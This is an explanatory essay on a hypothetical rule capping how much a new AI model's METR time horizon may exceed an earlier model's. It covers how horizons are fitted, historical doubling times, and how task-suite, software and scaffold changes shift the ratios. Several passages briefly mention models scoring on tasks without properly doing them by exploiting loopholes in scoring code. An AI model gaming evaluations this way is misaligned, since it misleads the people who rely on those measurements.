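# Capping growth between AI models by the ratio of their time horizons

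## What a time horizon is and how a cap on its ratio would work

An AI model's time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do by how long the task takes people. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since published horizons for new models, mostly on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

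Time horizons are lengths of time, so dividing one by another gives a horizon ratio. If the old model has a horizon of one hour and the new one has a horizon of four hours, the ratio is four. One possible rule for AI development is that a new model's horizon may be no more than a fixed multiple of an earlier model's. Such a ratio cap is hypothetical, but limiting the steps between AI models requires some way to measure them, and the time horizon is an obvious candidate.

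### From timed tasks to a fitted curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it. It uses 170 tasks and more than 800 timed human attempts, known as human baselines. Most came from hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. One very slow attempt distorts this mean less than it would an ordinary average. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no usable human time and estimated the length themselves.

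Then the model attempts the same tasks, about eight times each. It works inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Finally, the researchers fit a curve to the results:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit produces two numbers for each model, h and β. The 50% time horizon is h, because when a task is h long, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In terms of odds, the formula is p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β, so when β is 1, a task twice as long has half the odds of success.

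According to a March note on its modelling choices (METR, 2026), METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the result. The horizon at any other success rate p is then h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β), which for 80% is h · (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose a model attempts five tasks eight times each. The tasks and human times below are examples from Kwa and colleagues' suite, but the model and its scores are made up.

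| Task | Human time | Successes out of 8 | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds | 8 | over 99% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 8 | 99% |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 7 | 88% |
| Write a script that converts data between two formats | 56 minutes | 4 | 53% |
| Speed up a trading simulation with custom graphics-chip code | 8 hours | 1 | 10% |

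The best fit has h at about 62 minutes and β at about 1.05. As a check on the last row, ln 62 − ln 480 is about −2.05. Multiplying this by 1.05 gives −2.15, and σ(−2.15) is about 0.10. The model's 50% horizon is 62 minutes, and its 80% horizon, by the formula above, is about 16 minutes. Both figures are points on the fitted curve, and no task had either length. With only five tasks, the curve would be very uncertain.

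Some short descriptions of the measure are misleading. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* first describes a model's horizon as the duration of the longest task it can complete, then sets out the curve fit correctly. Under the first description, the invented model would have a horizon of eight hours because it finished the eight-hour task once.

### What two hours means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, though it is often taken to mean that a model can work on its own for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation publishes its measurements, notes that AI models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, in large part because they can often write code in one go and have fewer things to look up. A model may therefore finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time. Similarly,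 leaving a model running for two days does not give it a two-day horizon.

Short tasks do not add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them. A real multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem.

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, even near its 50% time horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

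The two hours also depend on who does the task. METR times people who have little background in each task, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues gave such contractors real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81.

### The rule, and the reason for it

In symbols, the ratio cap is:

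h_new / h_old ≤ k

Both horizons must come from the same tasks at the same success rate, and the rule's drafter chooses the number k. If k is 2, the successor to the invented model could have a horizon of up to 124 minutes. If the slope of the curve stayed the same, the success rate would rise from 53% to about 70% on the 56-minute task and from 10% to about 19% on the eight-hour task. Doubling the horizon is thus a fairly moderate change on any one task. It also doesn't double the work that people can hand over. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) points out that a model that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention takes more labour.

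A cap limits each step so that people can learn from one model before a much stronger one arrives. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which Fortune (2025) covered, treats this as a principle called iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, studies how people use it, and improves the safety measures before the next release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later case in which limited internal use of a model exposed failures that earlier tests had missed, after which staff paused access and built new tests. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous behaviour. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight"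 and argues that developers need time to learn from them. This reasoning assumes that lessons from a weaker model still apply to a stronger one. That seems more plausible for a model with twice the horizon than for one with fifty times the horizon, but comparing horizons cannot establish whether it is true.

### What a drafter must fix

The inequality is short, but it leaves a good deal open. Before anyone could apply it, a drafter would have to settle:

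- The tasks, along with the scaffold in which models attempt them. When METR (2026) re-measured 14 models in January on a larger task suite and new software, the estimate for each of them moved somewhat. A new model's horizon from one suite divided by an old model's horizon from another would mix progress with a change of ruler.
- The success rate. The ratio between two models is the same at 80% as at 50% only if their curves have the same slope.
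- The reference model. If it is the developer's own previous model, a company that has fallen behind could not catch up in one step, even to a level its rivals already sell. If it is the best model from any company, the cap restrains only whoever is in front. The drafter also has to say whether a model counts from its release or from its first use inside the company.
- The number k.
- The minimum interval between one step and the next.
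- Who measures, and by when. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. It involves about a thousand runs, and human reviewers check suspicious ones for cases where the model got the score without properly doing the task. METR does not promise to cover every model: in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no published horizon. A rule that named one of these as its reference model would have had nothing to divide by.

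Without a minimum interval between releases, the cap limits very little. Under a cap of 2, a developer whose model has a one-hour horizon cannot go straight to 600 hours. But it can release a model at 1.9 hours, then one at 3.6, then one at 6.9, and reach 613 hours with the tenth release, complying with the rule at every step. If the models came out a week apart, this would take less than three months, and nobody would have time to learn much from any of them.

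Developers already release models often enough for this to matter. Between August 2025 and April 2026, METR added horizons for five models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. A cap of 2 would have allowed the horizon to double at each of the four steps between them, a sixteenfold increase in about eight months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, against about 5 for Opus 4.5, which came out two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, but at face value the ratio is 2.4, which exceeds a cap of 2. If Anthropic had released a model with an 8-hour horizon in between, the two ratios would have been 1.6 and 1.5, both within the cap, and the 12-hour model could have come out on the same day.

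Adding a minimum interval between steps limits how fast the horizon can grow. If each step multiplies the horizon by at most k and steps are at least m months apart, the horizon can double no faster than once every m / log₂ k months.

| Cap k | Minimum interval | Largest growth in a year | Fastest doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | no limit | no limit |
| 1.5 | 1 month | about 130-fold | 1.7 months |
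| 2 | 3 months | 16-fold | 3 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4-fold | 6 months |
| 4 | 12 months | 4-fold | 6 months |

The growth a cap allows depends on both its ratio and the interval between models. A cap of 1.5 every month permits over thirty times as much growth in a year as a cap of 4 every twelve months. A cap of 2 every six months allows the same yearly growth as a cap of 4 every twelve, but with smaller jumps and less time for people to get used to each model before the next. A cap restrains developers only if horizons would otherwise grow faster than it allows. According to METR's January note, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the first time-horizon paper, doubling about every three and a half months. At that pace, a cap of 2 every six months would slow growth, but a cap of 2 every three months would not.

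A compulsory wait would also delay minor updates that barely change the horizon. One way to avoid this is to compare each new model with the best one that existed six months earlier, instead of with its immediate predecessor. Developers could then release as often as they liked, but a series of small steps would gain them nothing, because each one would be compared with the same older model.

### Why a ratio and not a fixed line

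The simpler alternative is a threshold, a horizon at which special duties or a ban would begin. Kwa and colleagues use one month of human work, about 167 hours, as a marker in their forecasts, and they do not rule out that a model at that level could be capable of catastrophic harm. If a legislature adopted that figure, a model could jump eightyfold, from 2 hours to 160, without reaching the threshold. Above 167 hours, the threshold would not distinguish small jumps from large ones. A ratio cap applies at every level, and nobody has to know in advance which horizon is dangerous.

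A ratio is also less sensitive to some errors in the human times. The formula contains h and t only as the difference of their logarithms, so if every task length is too high by the same factor, every horizon is too high by that factor and the ratio does not change. For example, METR estimates that using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would raise average human times by about 25%. That could raise a model's horizon from 140 hours to 175, past a 167-hour threshold, but if the 25% applied evenly to short and long tasks, the model's ratio to an earlier model would not change. Errors from the choice of tasks also partly cancel, because an unusually easy set raises the horizons of all models. The cancellation is far from complete, since METR describes the error bars for comparisons between models as only "a bit smaller" than those for single models.

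A cap on the ratio has no direct connection to danger. A move from one minute to three breaks a cap of 2 just as a move from one week to three weeks does, and few people would want a law to stop the first. A drafter could apply the cap only above some minimum horizon, which would bring back a threshold in a smaller role. Existing proposals leave room for a cap with or without a minimum. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists speed limits and pacing among five principles for legislation, and a ratio cap would be one way to quantify them.

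The ratio of two models' time horizons would be useful only if equal ratios stood for roughly equal steps, and there is some evidence that they do not. Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

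## METR's 2019–2025 trend and the size of a permitted step

Anyone choosing k would probably look first at how fast horizons have grown in the past. The longest record comes from Kwa and colleagues, who measured 12 leading models from early 2019 to spring 2025. Even if horizons usually grew a little less than twofold in six months, the record of actual releases suggests that a cap of 2 over the same interval would not easily allow ordinary progress while stopping only unusual jumps.

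### Six years on one set of tasks

The 170 tasks come from three collections. HCAST supplies 97, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplies seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, each fixed at eight hours. The other 66, called SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), are single steps that take one to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files most likely contains a password. The researchers wrote SWAA because the oldest models could do almost nothing longer. GPT-3 scored zero on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. GPT-2 could not work in the scaffold, so the researchers assigned it a zero on those tasks.

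The human attempts add up to 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the SWAA tasks but only 286 of 558 at the longer ones. Since a task's length depends only on successful attempts, Kwa and colleagues suspect that their longest tasks are longer than their ratings. If so, AI models have improved faster than the measured trend.

The 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in February 2019, to about 110 minutes for its o3, released in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days, or just under seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The first version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, appeared in March 2025, before o3's release, and its leading model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. Exponential growth fits the data well, with an R² of at least 0.96, while linear growth fits badly.

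The doubling time, like a ratio, is less sensitive to shared errors than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error matters less for deriving k from the trend, because the calculation needs only the doubling time.

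### From a doubling time to a ratio

If horizons double every D months, a horizon that starts at h₀ reaches h₀ · 2^(t/D) after t months. Dividing two such values g months apart cancels h₀ and leaves:

ratio = 2^(g / D)

If time horizons double every seven months, they grow by a factor of 2^(6/7), or about 1.8, in six months. So a drafter who wanted to hold developers to the 2019–2025 pace, with one step every six months, would set k at about 1.8.

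More recent measurements show faster growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 update with a changed task suite, puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

| Doubling time | Expected ratio after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
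|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019–2025) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 4.3 months (since 2023, as of January 2026) | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| 3.6 months (reported November 2026) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 |

The choice of period matters more than the statistical uncertainty in the original trend, so someone could cite METR in support of either a strict cap or a loose one. The interval of 166 to 240 days corresponds to a six-month ratio between 1.7 and 2.1. But METR's January update alone gives doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, which correspond to six-month ratios of 1.9, 2.6 and 4.1.

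### What a cap of 2 would have allowed

Suppose a cap of 2 had applied from GPT-2 onward, and developers had always used the full allowance. The table compares the resulting limits with the horizons of the best models actually released. The horizons are METR's, from its original task suite, and the release dates come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's data.

| Date | Best model and its horizon | Limit at 2 every seven months | Limit at 2 every year |
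|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2, 2.4 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, 8.9 seconds | 9.6 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5, 36 seconds | 77 seconds | 19 seconds |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, 5.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 38 seconds |
| December 2024 | o1, 41 minutes | 20 minutes | 77 seconds |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 4.8 hours | 82 minutes | 2.6 minutes |

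Up to GPT-4, the best models stayed below the seven-month limit or very close to it. By late 2025, the best model was at three and a half times the limit. The yearly cap would have been much stricter. Its limit in November 2025 would have been less than half of GPT-4's horizon, so it would still have prohibited GPT-4, which people had been using since March 2023.

GPT-4 landed almost exactly on the seven-month line, but its horizon was nearly nine times that of GPT-3.5, which had reached less than half of its limit. A ratio cap compares a new model with an older model rather than with the trend line, so the drafter would have to decide whether developers can save up growth they didn't use. If they can, a long period of slow growth could legally end in a very large jump, which the cap is supposed to prevent.

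### How uneven the real steps were

Between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sixteen of the models METR measured on its original suite set a new time-horizon record. The table compares each one's horizon, as a ratio, with that of the previous record holder and that of the best model that existed seven months before its release. The GPT and o-series models are OpenAI's, the Claude models are Anthropic's, and Grok 4 is xAI's.

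| New leader | Released | 50% horizon | Days since previous leader | Ratio to previous leader | Ratio to best model seven months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8.9 sec | 469 | 3.71 | 3.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | Mar 2022 | 36.3 sec | 656 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 5.4 min | 364 | 8.93 | 8.93 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Nov 2023 | 8.5 min | 237 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 min | 189 | 1.08 | 1.70 |
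| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 18.7 min | 38 | 2.03 | 2.20 |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | 22.0 min | 84 | 1.18 | 2.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | Oct 2024 | 29.6 min | 40 | 1.35 | 3.48 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 41.1 min | 44 | 1.39 | 4.84 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 56.1 min | 81 | 1.36 | 3.00 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 94 min | 51 | 1.68 | 4.27 |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 109 min | 84 | 1.16 | 2.65 |
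| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 2025 | 114 min | 27 | 1.05 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 138 min | 2 | 1.21 | 3.36 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | 173 min | 104 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 289 min | 5 | 1.67 | 3.07 |

Both the steps and the gaps between them vary widely. GPT-4 came a year after GPT-3.5, and the 207-day trend predicts a ratio of 3.4 for that gap, but the actual ratio was 8.9. For the step to GPT-3.5, the trend predicts 9.0, but the actual ratio was 4.1. Measurement error may explain part of this. GPT-3.5's horizon of 36 seconds lies between the longest SWAA tasks and the shortest HCAST tasks, where the suite has few tasks. An underestimate there would make the step to GPT-3.5 look too small and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 look too large.

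If each leader's time horizon had been capped at twice the previous leader's, four of the sixteen would have broken the cap: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have broken it only narrowly, with a horizon 2.03 times that of GPT-4o. Kwa and colleagues list slightly different horizons for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, 18.22 and 9.17 minutes, which give a ratio of 1.99 and would have put Claude 3.5 Sonnet within the cap.

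If each leader is instead compared with the best model of seven months earlier, thirteen of the sixteen break a cap of 2, even though one doubling every seven months is roughly the long-run trend. One reason is that half of the sixteen steps were larger than the 207-day trend predicts for the time between the two models, so a cap set exactly at the trend would stop many ordinary releases. Another is that the earlier model is often much more than seven months older than the new leader. The rule would have compared o1 with GPT-4 Turbo, which was 13 months older, and the trend predicts a ratio of about 3.8 over 13 months. Faster growth since 2024 accounts for much of the rest.

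A drafter could raise k to permit ordinary releases, but k would have to be about 5 to permit every leading model after GPT-4. If developers then used the whole allowance every time, horizons would double every three months, more than twice as fast as in 2019–2025. A drafter could avoid this by combining a loose cap on short periods with a tighter one on long periods. Claude Opus 4.5 had 34 times the horizon of the best model two years before it, while the long-run trend would have produced an increase of about 12 times, so even a two-year cap with some slack would have restrained developers by late 2025.

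### The case for the historical pace

The main argument for using the historical pace is that regulators, employers and safety researchers have some experience with time horizons that double about every seven months, and much less with horizons that grow tenfold in a year. A limit based on past data is also easier to defend than an arbitrary round number.

Anthropic already uses past pace as a yardstick in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets one of the policy's thresholds if AI capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and if AI's own contribution plausibly explains the difference. The policy refers to overall capabilities, not time horizons. For time horizons, doubling the pace would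 halve the doubling time and so square the ratio for any given gap. A six-month ratio of 1.8 would become 3.3, which is close to what METR's November figure implies.

But the trend relates horizons to release dates and contains no information about harm. It reflects how far developers got with the money and chips they had. According to Kwa and colleagues, the computing power used to train the most impressive language models grew at least 10,000-fold after GPT-2. Nobody set the pace of one doubling every seven months on the basis of safety. Society got through the earlier doublings, but that is weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

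Institutions also have less relevant experience than six years of data suggests. Going from 2 seconds to 110 minutes takes almost twelve doublings, and eight of them happened below ten minutes. Few institutions needed to prepare for models to go from two-second tasks to four-second ones. Kwa and colleagues describe ten minutes as the length at which tasks can include the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, and about an hour as the shortest length for a job that someone might pay for by itself. When o3 came out, institutions had seen only about one doubling above an hour.

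The same ratio also adds far more working time at a long horizon than at a short one. A doubling added two seconds to GPT-2's horizon and would add 110 minutes to o3's. It would take a model from 84 hours, about two weeks of full-time work, to 168 hours, about one working month. If the slope of the fitted curve stays the same, each of these doublings improves the odds of success on any given task by the same factor. However, the tasks that come within reach are very different, and so is the damage a model could do by completing them.

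A drafter could instead limit the number of hours added per step, but that would leave early progress almost unrestricted and nearly stop later progress. If every step could add two hours, a one-hour horizon could triple, while a 100-hour horizon could grow by only 2%.

### When the pace changes

The original data showed signs of acceleration. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay significantly above the long-run trend, and in exploratory work, models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months, but they had too few models to put much weight on this. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. In 2026, Cotra started from the long-run trend, which implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised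 her median forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

A fixed k becomes stricter as progress speeds up. Under a cap of 1.8 every six months, developers on the old trend would hardly notice the rule. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, they would reach the limit after about three months, then wait another three. Starting from an eight-hour horizon, a cap of 2 every seven months would keep developers from reaching a one-month horizon for almost three years, compared with about 16 months at the November 2026 pace without a cap. People who want a slowdown may see this as the point of the rule, but it would then hold back normal progress, and the pressure to relax it would grow as developers lost more by waiting.

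Updating k to match the recent trend would be worse. The permitted six-month step would have risen from 1.8 to 3.2 just as progress accelerated, so developers could loosen the cap by moving faster. Anthropic's threshold avoids this by using a baseline from a period before AI did much of the research. A ratio cap could do the same, but it would then hold companies to a slower pace than they had already reached.

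Whether the old or the new pace is the better guide depends partly on why growth accelerated. Kwa and colleagues suggested that companies might have gained a one-time boost from training models to take many steps toward a goal. If so, growth could slow again, and a k based on the fast years would be too high. They also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed up growth further. There is now some evidence for this at Anthropic. According to Cotra, METR investigators found that capabilities there improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI automation was probably the main reason the faster pace continued. They measured the pace with an index of overall capabilities, and much of their evidence is not public. If they are right, a cap based on the recent pace would let models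 that speed up research also raise the limit on their successors.

The acceleration may be limited to some kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found faster improvement on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. A k based on recent software horizons might therefore be too loose for other kinds of work.

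Growth could eventually exceed any fixed k. An AI system that could do every task human experts can do, however long, with at least a 50% success rate would have an infinite 50% horizon. To reach that point, horizons would have to grow faster than exponentially. METR considers this a good argument that they eventually will, though it has little data on how the curve would bend. The ratio between such a system's horizon and any earlier model's would also be infinite, so a ratio cap, taken literally, would ban the system whatever the value of k and however slowly developers had approached it. In practice, evaluators can only test models on tasks of finite length, so whether the cap allowed the system would depend on the longest tasks they had.

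## January 2026: the same models on a changed task suite

The choice of tasks also affects whether growth between ordinary models exceeds the cap. In January 2026, METR replaced its original task suite, TH1, with a larger one called TH1.1, moved to new evaluation software, and measured 14 models again. The models had not changed, so any change in the ratio between two of them came from the tasks, the software or chance. For several pairs, the ratio moved from one side of 2 to the other.

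### What METR changed

TH1 had 170 tasks and TH1.1 has 228. METR removed 15 tasks, edited 53 and added 73, so 102 of the original tasks carried over unchanged. The new tasks all came from HCAST, which already supplied most of the longer tasks, and they had passed METR's quality checks since the first suite came out. Most of the removed or edited tasks had a flaw, such as a confusing description, a mistake in the scoring code, or a loophole that let a model score without doing the work. METR changed the human time for 26 of the edited tasks.

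The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which helps measure the strongest models, but METR has timed people on only 5 of these 31 and relies on estimates for the rest. According to Nguyen and Fithian, experts estimated the lengths of 29% of the tasks in the whole suite, compared with 12% (21 of 170) in TH1.

### The ratios before and after

METR lists old and new 50% horizons for seven models.

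| Model | Released | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

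Because the changes were so uneven, many ratios moved a long way.

| Older and newer model | Ratio on TH1 | Ratio on TH1.1 | Under a cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.09 | 1.50 | over on TH1 only |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 | 1.68 | 2.02 | over on TH1.1 only |
| Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 | 1.60 | 2.12 | over on TH1.1 only |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.77 | within on both |
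| o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.07 | 2.64 | over on both |
| GPT-4 Turbo and o3 | 11.1 | 33.6 | over on both |

With GPT-5 as the reference model, a cap of 2 would have blocked Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1. Claude Opus 4.5 would have passed easily on TH1.1, because GPT-5's horizon rose much more than its own did. The five models from 2025 make ten pairs, and a cap of 2 gives different results on the two suites for three of them. Two of those three changed in the opposite direction, with the newer model within the cap on TH1 and over it on TH1.1.

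Comparing models released further apart does not stop the ratio from depending on the task suite. GPT-4 Turbo and o3 came out 17 months apart, and the ratio between their horizons tripled from TH1 to TH1.1 because GPT-4 Turbo's horizon fell while o3's rose. A long-period cap of one doubling every four months would allow about twentyfold growth in 17 months. o3 would have been well within that limit on TH1 and far over it on TH1.1.

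Mixing horizons from the two suites can give a worse ratio than using either suite alone. For example, dividing Claude Opus 4.5's TH1.1 horizon by GPT-5's TH1 horizon gives 2.3, which is higher than the ratio between the two models on either suite.

METR points out that the new horizons generally lie within the old confidence intervals, so changes of this size are unsurprising. But a regulator has to decide whether a model exceeds the cap, and for these pairs the decision would have depended on an update to the task suite that METR made largely for quality control.

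### Changing only the software

METR replaced Vivaria, the evaluation software it built in 2023, with Inspect, a widely used open-source system from the UK government's AI Security Institute. To measure the effect of the switch, METR ran five models on the TH1 tasks in both systems.

| Model | Vivaria | Ratio to model above | Inspect | Ratio to model above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | | 6.0 min | |
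| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 6.1 | 59 min | 9.8 |
| o3 | 94 min | 1.7 | 78 min | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 1.3 | 164 min | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 2.4 | 270 min | 1.6 |

Under Vivaria, the step from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 exceeds a cap of 2, but the step from o3 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not. Under Inspect, only the step from o3 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 exceeds it.

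Not all of this can be attributed to the software, because a model's results vary from run to run even when nothing else changes. METR compared each model's scores task by task and found a statistically significant difference for only two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, which both did better under Vivaria. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third under Inspect, but the difference in its scores could easily be due to chance. Only three individual tasks showed a significant difference. METR concluded that most of the overall change between TH1 and TH1.1 comes from the tasks and from random variation between runs, and that the software accounts for a small share.

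The horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 support this, since METR ran both models on both suites in both systems. The ratio of their horizons is 1.7 under Vivaria and 1.3 under Inspect on the old tasks, and 2.1 under both systems on the new tasks. (METR's final estimates, which differ by a few minutes, give the 2.02 in the earlier table.) METR also measured the original GPT-4 on the new tasks in Vivaria, so the move to Inspect cannot explain why its horizon fell by 35%.

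### The choice of scaffold

The scaffold could also affect the ratio, because a model with better tools might complete longer tasks. METR mostly uses two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model repeatedly takes an action and looks at the result. In Triframe, before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals.

Some people have doubted METR's results because AI companies put far more work into their own coding products than METR puts into the software it uses to test models. In *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, METR (2026) checked this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. It compared the results with earlier runs of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, resampling the data many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe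 in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Allowing Claude Opus 4.5 to process four times as much text in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

One likely reason is that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it goes along, while METR's tests involve no human help. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a task by offering to do more, even though there was no user to reply.

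METR's preliminary measurements suggest that the best scaffold depends on the model, with Claude Opus 4.5 doing better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. If a ratio cap required one scaffold for both, ReAct would probably lower GPT-5's horizon and raise the ratio, while Triframe would probably lower Claude Opus 4.5's horizon and reduce the ratio. METR instead picks a scaffold for each model after trying it on a small, separate set of tasks. That seems fairer, but under a cap the evaluator would have to make the choice, because a developer would have good reason to lower the ratio by recommending a better scaffold for the old model than for the new one.

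### Why the trend became faster

The new suite also changed the growth rate from which a drafter might derive k. METR calculates a doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. TH1.1 lowered the early points and raised the later ones, so the line became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the first and last models in the table above, came out 986 days apart and roughly illustrate the change. Between them, the horizon grew 54-fold on TH1, doubling every 172 days, and 91-fold on TH1.1, doubling every 151 days. METR's figures use more models, and the set is slightly different for each suite.

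Basing k on the trend since 2023 would have given a six-month cap of 2.2 with TH1 and 2.6 with TH1.1. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old horizons in both calculations.

The 131-day doubling time is only just inside TH1's 95% confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval is meant to show how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but TH1.1 kept 155 of the old 170 tasks, some of them edited. *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a 2026 reanalysis of METR's public data, also counts 1,707 runs that appear in both releases, so the two suites are not independent checks on each other. A completely new suite could have moved the doubling time further.

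METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considers this a natural result of updating the suite without rigid selection criteria. It has described its principles for choosing tasks in several places, but not in a form that would let someone else draw an equivalent sample. The selection also shifts over time because METR, according to its January note, mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in one or two years.

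A horizon has an exact meaning only for a particular population of tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian include a task distribution in their formal definition. Changing the distribution changes the horizon itself, as well as how precisely anyone can measure it. METR wrote in March that the choice of tasks was the most important source of uncertainty in its horizons, ahead of any choice in the statistical analysis.

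If a law defined the population more strictly, for example as a random sample of paid software jobs, the horizon might stop working as a measure. According to METR, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, even though price should be a reasonable guide to the hours involved. If success does not fall as jobs get longer, no job length can sensibly serve as the horizon.

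### Freezing or renewing the suite

A legislature could instead name one suite and require evaluators to use it for every comparison, with the same scoring code and statistical method. The ratio between two models would then vary only with chance. But a frozen suite would keep its faults. Within a year of publishing TH1, METR had removed or redefined 55 of TH1's 170 tasks. Such faults do not reliably cancel out in a ratio, because a loophole helps only the models that find it.

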